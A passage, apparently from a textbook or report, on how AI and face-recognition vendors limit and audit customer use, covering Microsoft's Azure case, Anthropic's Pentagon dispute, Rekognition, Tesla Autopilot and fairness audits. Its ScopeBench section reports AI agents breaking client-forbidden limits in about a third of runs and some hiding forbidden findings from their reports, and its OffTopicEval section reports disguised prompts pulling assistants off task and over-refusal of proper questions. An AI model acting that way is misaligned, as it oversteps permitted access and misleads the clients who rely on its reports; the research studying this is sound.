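Even a vendor that runs a system on its own computers may have promised not to look at what the customer does with it. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms, which bound Israel's defence ministry like any other customer, prohibited this use.

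Microsoft started a review on 15 August, and its vice chair announced the result to staff on 25 September. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) explains that the company examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, because it protects customers' privacy. It found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services.

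Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its reporters had sources with information Microsoft could not obtain. A vendor can see from billing records how much storage a customer uses, where, and with which services, but not whether the files contain phone calls or payroll data. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says that outside journalism, not internal warnings, triggered the company's action.

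Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Because Microsoft ran the services, it could disable them without proving the breach in court. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The suspension ended Microsoft's part in storing the recordings, but the surveillance could continue elsewhere.

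Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. It still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company will tighten controls on work with national security agencies. Microsoft's summary lists closer review before it signs such contracts, periodic checks as circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These steps make sense for a vendor that can't read its customers' files, because they rely on what it can learn before a sale and from its own staff.

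The technology news site The Decoder notes that nobody examined the military data itself. In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations, including Amnesty International, called on Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. A vendor that opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation would lose the trust of hospitals and banks as well as armies. Customers could agree in advance to let an independent auditor inspect their files when there is evidence of a breach, but a military customer may refuse.

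A vendor can know even less about how its model is used when the model is one component of somebody else's system. Anthropic's Claude reached American military users partly through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school in Iran. He also said that a human makes the final decision. If so, Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike, even if Claude had helped select the target.

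### Limits on a government's lawful use

That ban was one of two limits at the centre of a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The government could have bought another model. Instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its actions on 27 February and 3 March designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in response.

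Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction on 26 March. In her view, the German broadcaster DW reports, the government was free not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for public criticism. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, according to Fortune (2026). The ruling protects a vendor's right to argue publicly for limits on the use of its products, but it does not oblige the government to accept them. The trade publication MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon need not keep using Claude.

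Anthropic is also fighting a separate designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that the court refused in April to block that designation while the case continues. After Lin's August ruling, a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Axios expected the government to appeal against the August ruling.

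The argument against letting vendors set such limits is that elected officials, legislators and courts should decide what the armed forces may do, since voters can't remove a company's managers. A vendor also lacks the secret information it would need to judge an operation, and a commander can't depend on software that the vendor might switch off halfway through.

On the other side, companies normally choose what they sell and to whom. A vendor may also know from its own tests that a model is too unreliable for a use the law allows, such as selecting targets without human approval. The law can also lag behind the technology. For example, rules written when analysts had to read messages one at a time may permit surveillance that becomes far more intrusive once software can read them all.

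The vendor's position seems strongest when it states a precise limit before signing and the government has other suppliers. According to DW, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. That made its refusal matter more and the Pentagon's worry about dependence more reasonable. A contract could reduce that worry by requiring notice before any suspension and naming a person with security clearance to settle disagreements.

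A limit in one company's contract also lasts only as long as the customer stays. By June 2026, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. If the new suppliers allow use for "all lawful purposes", only the law will protect Americans from AI surveillance.

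## Restricting use through access controls and product design

The contract for the fictional CV screener requires recruiters to open an application before rejecting the applicant. The vendor could build the same rule into the software by keeping the "reject" button inactive until a recruiter opens the application. The vendor would then have fewer breaches to detect, although an employer could still export the ranking to a spreadsheet and send rejections outside the software.

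### Seven technical limits

Most products combine several limits. The table lists the main ones, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended setting, such as a suggested cut-off score | Errors by customers who take the advice | Almost nothing | Any customer |
| Instructions to a language model, such as "discuss only this vacancy" | Most plain requests for something else | Some refusals of proper requests | The deployer, or a user who rewords the request |
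| Filter that blocks certain requests or answers | Whatever resembles known misuse | Upkeep, and more wrong refusals | The vendor, or a user who finds wording it misses |
| Fixed setting, such as the inactive "reject" button | The one action it controls | Time, and flexibility in unusual cases | The vendor, or a customer who moves the work to other software |
| Approval of customers | Sales to strangers and for declared misuse | Staff, delays and lost sales | An approved customer who lies about its purpose |
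| Withheld function, such as no automatic rejection | That function, for every customer | Legitimate uses of the function | The vendor, or a competitor who offers it |
| Withdrawal from a market | All use of the product there | All revenue there | The vendor, or a competitor who moves in |

Software limits are much weaker on models with published weights, which anyone can run without the vendor's instructions and filters.

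### A face recognition setting that police could ignore

Vendors of face recognition have tried most of these limits since 2018. Amazon began by recommending a setting for law enforcement. Its Rekognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the customer sets the confidence threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. At the default threshold of 80%, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 false matches. Wood (2018), in *Thoughts on machine learning accuracy*, replied for Amazon that 80% suited general uses and that the company recommended at least 99% for law enforcement.

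The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, did not follow this advice. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," its spokesperson told Gizmodo. According to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, more than 150 officers there ran over 1,000 searches in a year, some using artists' sketches of suspects.

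*About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that Amazon helped the office set up its system to list the most similar faces, however low their scores. Such a search always returns somebody, even if the culprit is not in the database. POGO also found an Amazon blog post, published with a police client, that used a threshold of 85%.

The office had a reason to ignore the recommendation. One of its own slides showed a correct match scored at 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The office also treated results as leads and forbade officers to act on them alone, though such policies have often failed to prevent wrongful arrests.

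Amazon could have fixed the threshold at 99% for police accounts. Instead, it told Gizmodo that police who used a lower threshold were not using the software irresponsibly, and it declined to say whether it tracked their settings. Yet when researchers reported errors or bias, Amazon objected that they had used the wrong threshold. This objection is weaker because Amazon's customers had not used the right threshold either.

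### The withdrawals of 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" face recognition. Within days, Amazon paused police use of its own system for one year, which it said it hoped would give Congress time to pass suitable rules (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was strong regulation.

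IBM's promise turned out to be the narrowest. *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* (Wilding, 2023) reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that would match photographs against a database, at first for immigration officials and later for the police. In September 2020, IBM had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The company replied that the system was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which it would need to pick out faces in a crowd. The contract may be consistent with the wording of the 2020 letter, but few readers of the letter would have expected it.

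Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and the pause is still in the May 2026 service terms of its cloud division, AWS. It applies only when police departments compare faces in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. Another clause sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that compare faces in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before the agency acts on a match, and the agency must publicly disclose its use of face recognition. Together, the two clauses suggest that law enforcement agencies other than police departments can still use the feature.

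Outsiders cannot easily check whether Amazon keeps to the pause. After the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure showed no violation, since the software has many features that do not involve faces. A former employee alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon maintains that it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

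### Microsoft's approval scheme

In June 2022, Microsoft kept its police ban and announced that other new customers would have to apply to use its face recognition service. Existing customers would lose access after a year unless Microsoft had approved their use. Applicants choose from a list of permitted uses, such as checking a customer's identity or controlling entry to a building.

Microsoft's current documentation lists the uses of face recognition that are open to governments, including finding missing persons and responding to emergencies that threaten life. Microsoft also allows officials to identify a suspect whom police have already caught, if the law specifically authorises this and the courts are independent. It forbids police anywhere in the world to run live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings.

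Approval lets a vendor turn away a customer before any harm occurs, but the vendor relies largely on what the applicant declares. Although Microsoft reserves the right to ask for this information again periodically, a customer approved to control entry to its offices could start tracking how long employees spend at their desks, and Microsoft might not find out.

In the same announcement, Microsoft withdrew the functions meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph. It said it dropped emotion inference mainly because experts do not agree on what an emotion is and because the link between expressions and feelings varies between regions and groups of people. The sample model card for a smile detector, described earlier, only included a warning against using the detector to detect emotion. Removing the function also protects people from customers who would not read such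 a warning.

Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app for blind people, which can describe the person in front of the user. The functions also remained on sale elsewhere. Haynes (2022) noted in *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* that they were common in software for advertising screens, which may show different advertisements to different viewers. The EU has since closed part of this gap by banning emotion inference at work and in schools, with medical and safety exceptions.

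A vendor also has to check that its new products do not bring back a function the vendor has removed. Language models that interpret pictures can also compare faces. In May 2024 Microsoft therefore extended its American police ban to face recognition through Azure OpenAI, its service for building applications on OpenAI's models. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*, the first version of the new rule accidentally left out the words "for facial recognition purposes". Until Microsoft corrected it, the rule would have stopped police departments from using the service even to summarise a report.

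### Other suppliers fill the gap

The restrictions at Amazon and Microsoft have lasted more than six years, but police who want face recognition can buy it elsewhere. Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, gave up face recognition in 2019 on the advice of its AI ethics board. In December 2025, Axon began a trial in the Canadian city of Edmonton with cameras meant to recognize about 7,000 people on a "high risk" list, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. The trial involved up to 50 officers, according to Biometric Update.

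In September 2026, South Africa's government technology agency was looking for a supplier of face recognition for police body and dashboard cameras (Burt, 2026, *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras*). This appears to be the use that Microsoft forbids worldwide. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs uses Clearview AI, another face recognition product. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) found that the software was operating months before the bureau published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

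Another company can also add a function that the original vendor has refused to provide. Flock, which sells cameras that read number plates, has said it will not add face recognition. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) describes how VIDIZMO offers to add it to data exported from Flock's cameras. *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a May 2026 email in which VIDIZMO promised a police official in Tennessee searches "by face, vehicle, or object in seconds". VIDIZMO's chief executive said it had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage. Flock could prevent this by blocking exports, but police need to export footage to give it to courts and defence lawyers.

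The case for withdrawing is that a company should not supply a tool it believes will harm people, even if another company will. A withdrawal by several large vendors may also delay adoption and give legislators time to act. The case against is that the remaining suppliers may be less careful, and a company that leaves can no longer insist on safeguards. Amazon hoped to give Congress time to legislate, but Congress did not do so, and police continued to make wrongful arrests using other companies' software. The withdrawals kept these companies out of some harmful uses, but there is little sign that withdrawing made police use of face recognition safer.

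### Driver assistance: alerts and built-in limits

Carmakers face a similar choice between warning users and limiting what a product will do. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. For years the car checked that drivers were paying attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. Tesla intended the steering function, Autosteer, for controlled-access motorways, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

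In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published findings on Autopilot from a review of 956 reported crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do.

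Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. But it did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was meant for.

NHTSA then opened a second investigation, into whether the recall had worked. By May 2024 it had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The update did not stop such crashes altogether, but a count of 20 among two million cars doesn't show whether the crash rate fell, because the rate also depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on.

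General Motors built stricter limits into its rival system, Super Cruise. It works only on roads that the company has approved, and a camera checks whether the driver is looking ahead. Drivers cannot dismiss the road limit as they could an alert. However, the limit makes the system less useful, and a driver can still be slow to react on an approved road.

In December 2025, California's motor vehicle regulator ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The next month, Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard in new cars in the United States and Canada. Buyers who want automatic steering now have to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that, like Autosteer, needs an attentive driver. NHTSA has been investigating that system since October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights.

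### Keeping an assistant on its task

Many companies build an assistant by giving a general language model written instructions about its job, but the assistant may still answer questions on other subjects. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that should only explain how the software works. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a correct answer may break professional or legal rules. The paper therefore says developers should specifically test for advice outside an assistant's task.

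Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this with 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and a personnel helper. The instructions for each described its role, what it could and could not discuss, and what to say when it had to refuse. The researchers then sent each assistant three kinds of question:

- 50 proper questions that belonged to its task.
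- 3,351 plain off-task questions, taken from a well-known test of general knowledge.
- The same 3,351 questions disguised to look as if they belonged to its task.

They also translated the questions into Chinese and Hindi. If *A* is the percentage of proper questions that the assistant accepts, and *R* is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-task questions, its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

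score = 2*AR* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Meta's Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of the proper questions in English (*A*). It refused 69.73% of the plain off-task questions and 4.21% of the disguised ones, so *R* is (69.73 + 4.21) ÷ 2 = 36.97%. The score is the harmonic mean of *A* and *R*, 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 ÷ (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93%. An ordinary average would be 68.3%. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives a low score to an assistant that does well on only one of the two measures, and zero to one that answers everything.

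| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-task refused | Disguised off-task refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best already scored near the top of the scale. Today's leading models probably do well too, but a vendor may choose a small, cheap model for a simple assistant, and the small models in this test did much worse. Even a high score does not guarantee that a model will always follow its instructions. Lei and colleagues reworded one question further and got leading models to answer a programming question outside their task.

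An assistant that has answered one off-task question is more likely to answer another. The personnel assistant built on Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-task questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after it had answered a disguised one. A vendor that tests only single questions would miss this drop.

The results show that a vendor cannot assume an assistant will stay within its stated purpose just because it was instructed to. They do not show that these assistants would give dangerous advice, because most of the off-task questions were harmless. Nobody is hurt, for example, when a bank's assistant answers a question about chemistry.

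Adding a short reminder after each question, telling the model to return to its instructions, raised Llama-3.3's score from 54% to 95%. But with the same reminder, Google's Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37% of proper questions, down from 74%. A reminder is easy to add, but the vendor has to test it on each model.

A vendor can also put a separate filter in front of the model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes one that developers can build using only examples of proper requests, which is useful because nobody can list every improper request in advance. The paper recommends combining the filter with other safeguards, including human review where the stakes are high.

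### Agents that cross a stated boundary

An agent can do more damage than an assistant that only answers questions, because it takes actions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested in September whether agents respect limits that prevent them from finishing a job. In each of 30 tasks, the agent's job was to check the security of a simulated website. It could complete the task only by doing something the client had forbidden, such as changing a record it was only supposed to read, so the correct response was to stop.

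The researchers ran eight models on the tasks, with and without the limits. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Completed the task when there were no limits | Stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 61% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 87% |

Trinity had the best record of the eight models, perhaps partly because it was rarely able to get far enough to break a rule. But more capable models did not always behave worse. Opus 4.8, the most capable, stayed within the limits twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

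In 227 of the 1,440 runs with limits, the agent submitted information it could have obtained only by breaking them. A language model read the records of the other runs and reported 331 more violations. A human expert who checked a sample agreed with 36 of 50 such reports and found no violations the model had missed. If the same proportion holds for the rest, agents broke the limits in about 32% of runs, not the 39% in the raw count.

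In 46 runs, the agent obtained the forbidden information but did not submit it. A client who read only the final report would have thought the agent had behaved properly. To find such cases, a vendor must record and review each action, which takes storage, money and access to what may be confidential work.

Caldwell and colleagues also stated the limits either as a casual message or as a formal set of rules. The formal version made no consistent difference, so a vendor whose agent ignores a limit should not expect to solve the problem by rewriting the limit in legal language.

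These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish a job without breaking a rule. The agents may also have detected that they were being tested, which could have raised or lowered the rates. All the tasks involved website security, so the figures may not apply to hiring. Still, they are a good reason to limit what an agent can do. If the CV screener's vendor forbids automatic rejection, it should not give the agent permission to email applicants. A recruiter then has to send the rejections, but the agent cannot send one however it interprets its instructions.

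### Approved customers for powerful models

In 2026, developers of the most capable language models began to limit access to approved customers more widely, especially for cybersecurity. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI checks the identity of security workers and lets those it approves use its models more freely for defensive work.

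Vendors can control requests to find software flaws better by approving users than by filtering text, because a defender and an attacker may send the same request. A filter that checks only the text must block both or allow both, while a vendor that knows who is asking has some evidence of the purpose. The vendor still has to watch for stolen accounts and dishonest employees.

These programmes tend to favour organisations that the vendor already knows. A bank with a security department can easily show that it is legitimate, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of companies may find this harder, even though a flaw in that software could be just as serious. Vendors could reduce this unfairness by accepting other evidence, such as a public record of past fixes.

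### Who is refused

Microsoft's face recognition scheme shows how requiring approval can exclude legitimate users. Only customers who work directly with its account teams qualify, and Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. It aims to reply within 5 to 10 business days, though some reviews take longer. Replying to a developer's complaint on Microsoft's support forum, Yutong blamed a large number of applications and did not expect the policy to end soon. A two-person charity may therefore be unable to buy a service available to a large retailer.

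Broad bans also block useful work. Amazon lets American police compare faces to find a missing child. Microsoft approves the same use for governments but excludes American police departments from its service entirely. A total ban is easier to enforce because the vendor only has to ask who the customer is. Amazon's exception helps in more cases, but the company has to trust police when they say a search is for a missing person.

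Wrong refusals may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* warns. The OffTopicEval results contain a striking example. The reminder that helped Llama-3.3 had these effects on the share of proper questions that another model, Mistral 24B, accepted:

| Language | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 80% |
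| Chinese | 75% | 30% |
| Hindi | 67% | 19% |

With the reminder, the assistant refused four out of five proper questions in Hindi, and the gap in wrong refusals between English and Hindi widened from about 7 percentage points to 61. A vendor that tested only in English would have missed this and thought the reminder a clear success, since the model also refused more off-task questions.

A limit meant to prevent discrimination can have the same problem. Suppose the vendor of the CV screener blocks every question that mentions disability, so that recruiters cannot ask the software to mark down disabled applicants. The filter would also block a recruiter's request for help arranging a sign-language interpreter for an interview. Before switching it on, the vendor should collect some legitimate requests that mention disability, count how many the filter refuses, and give recruiters a way to ask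 a person to review a refusal.

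## Checking whether the measures work

Suppose the vendor of the fictional CV screener has retrained its model on relabelled data, put the career-break warning on the screen and locked the "reject" button until a recruiter opens the application. The vendor still needs evidence about what happens at its customers to show that these employers now reject fewer qualified women who have had a career break.

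### Five levels of evidence

Evidence about a measure comes at five levels, each used to answer a different question. Evidence at the later levels usually takes more resources to gather. The table gives one test for each measure.

| Level and question | Warning label | Training-data review | Use restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the measure exist? | Look for the warning in the current model card and on the recruiter's screen | Ask for the dated record of the review | Find the clause in the contract and the lock in the software |
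| 2. Is the vendor's account of it true? | Repeat the test behind the warning's figures | Recalculate the label ratio from the raw records | Try to reject an unread application from a test account |
| 3. Do readers understand it? | Ask recruiters what they would do with a flagged CV | Give buyers the datasheet and ask which jobs the data do not cover | Describe ten uses and ask recruiters which ones the contract forbids |
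| 4. Do deployers act on it? | Count how many flagged CVs recruiters read in full | Count how many buyers ran their own test for a job the data do not cover | Count how often recruiters reject within seconds of opening a CV, or export the ranking |
| 5. Does harm fall? | Compare wrongful rejections with and without the warning | Compare wrongful rejections under the old and the corrected model | Compare wrongful rejections with and without the lock |

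A measure can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Many American police departments had a clear and accurate rule against arresting people on a face recognition match alone, but officers broke it. Research on vendors' measures also tends to stop before the fifth level. Studies of model cards mostly test whether readers understand them, disclaimer experiments test whether people change their answers, and studies of staying on task test whether an assistant obeys its instructions.

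### What companies disclose

Most public evidence is about the first level. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are general models that other companies build products on. A developer got one point for each item it disclosed from a list of 100 kinds of information. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

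Five of the 100 points concern the acceptable use policy. All 13 companies earned the two points for disclosing who may use their models and for what. The other three are for disclosing how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the policy differs between regions. Anthropic earned all three, five companies earned two, six earned one, and Meta earned none. A company that publishes its enforcement figures gets the same credit whether it catches most violations or very few.

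Eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they add after a model's initial training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well these work. None released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that there are no standardised data for tracking fairness over time.

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) reported an average score of 37 and a top score of 54. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Companies may not have changed as much as these figures suggest, because the researchers changed their methods. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out information that had not been public. For 2025 they made many of the questions stricter. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and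 only nine stayed the same.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. A company's score depends partly on the effort it puts into answering. In 2025, companies gained almost 10 points on average after they saw their first scores and responded.

### New York City's audit law

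Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether an organization is required to take a measure. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a recent bias audit and to notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

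The 95% of employers without a published audit may have no tool that the law covers, may believe that their tools are exempt, or may be breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer with a poor selection-rate ratio has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

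In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations. A low number of recorded violations may therefore reflect the quality of the inspections more than employers' compliance.

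### A false claim about bias

A vendor's published claims can be wrong. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells face recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised that its software performed with "zero gender or racial bias" and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the first claim and that the second was false because the company had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them.

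IntelliVision settled, and the final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, bars it from making claims about its software's accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The order defines this as objective testing by qualified people, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must also record the dates and results of its tests, the method, and the source and number of images. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, and each violation can cost up to $51,744.

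Customers could have doubted IntelliVision's claims before the FTC's order. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that results from NIST, the US standards institute, undermined them. The order applies only to what IntelliVision says about its software, so the company could comply by making no claims about bias and running no tests, and buyers would learn nothing about whether the software is biased.

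The case also left the meaning of "bias" open. Andrew Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, agreed that the software had substantially different error rates for different sexes and races. But he wrote that he was not voting to "fix the meaning of 'bias'", and that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition. An auditor therefore has to agree on a definition with the vendor before testing.

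### How an auditor checks a fairness claim

1. Rewrite the claim so that a test could disprove it. It should name the measure of fairness, the groups, the version of the software and the largest gap that the vendor considers acceptable.
2. Choose test cases independently of the vendor, from the population in its statement of intended use. Ask for proof that the model did not train on them. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data.
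3. Decide on the groups, the error measure and the number of cases before seeing any results.
4. Run the version on sale, with the settings and cut-off scores that customers use.
5. Report every gap with its margin of error, including the gaps that look bad.
6. Find out how the vendor produced its own figures, and who checked them.

An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a "significant" gap by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A vendor can exploit this by trying several fairness measures and publishing only the best result.

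A broad search for bias is still useful if the auditor treats its results as leads. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, gave AI agents invented identities of different races, genders and political views, then had them choose between two actions in everyday situations. They found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly, many of them outside hiring and the other areas that audits usually cover. But each group had only 20 agents, and the researchers could replace a situation that showed no difference up to three times. They therefore present the list as discovered cases, not an estimate of how common such bias is. An auditor who finds a problem this way should retest it on new cases.

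The sixth step goes beyond what many auditors do. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which examines a system's results, from "assurance", which also examines how people design, build and run it. Their method includes interviews with everyone from managers to the people affected, and a rubric for each stage of the work. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. They also interviewed six experts about the method. They did not test whether systems with better processes do less harm, so a good score for process cannot replace a test of the results.

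### How many test cases an auditor needs

Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants in one group and 8% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's "power"), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists (the "significance level"). The number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

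where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Here,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009 = about 1,055

The gap appears squared in the formula, so small gaps need very large tests:

| Error rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 138 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,146 |

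The 1,055 applicants the auditor needs must all be qualified, because only a qualified applicant can be wrongly rejected. If a group makes up 2% of all applicants and one in five of its members is qualified, the auditor would have to collect about 1,055 ÷ (0.02 × 0.2) = 264,000 applications to find enough of them, and few employers receive that many.

A smaller test, with 100 qualified people in each group, would detect the difference between error rates of 5% and 8% only about 14% of the time. If it missed the difference, the vendor could truthfully advertise that an independent audit found "no statistically significant difference", even though its tool makes 60% more errors in one group than in the other. A buyer should ask how large a gap the test could have detected. With 100 people in each group and an error rate of 5% in the first, the rate in the second would have to be about 17% for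 an 80% chance of detection.

Adding more people from the larger group helps only up to a point. In this example, the auditor would need at least 642 people from the group with the 8% error rate, no matter how many came from the other group. Pooling records from several employers or years usually helps more, if the software stayed the same. Merging several small groups into one also increases the sample size, but it can hide a serious problem in one of them.

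Another option is to submit two copies of a CV that differ in only one detail, such as a career break. This test generally needs fewer cases because the two applicants are otherwise identical. It shows whether the tool penalises that detail, but not whether real applicants from the group do worse for other reasons, such as the wording of their CVs. If none of these options is practical, the auditor should publish the wide margin of error and state that the test cannot settle the question for that group.

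### What happened after companies were named

The best-known audit of commercial AI seems to have led to better products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess gender from photographs. They found very high error rates for darker-skinned women and named the companies publicly. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the programs. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, to 17% at IBM and below 5% at the other two, and the gaps between groups had narrowed.

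Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Those programs misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The contrast with the companies named in the first audit suggests that publicity made the difference, but the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos. Their programs may always have been worse, or may have been improving as well.

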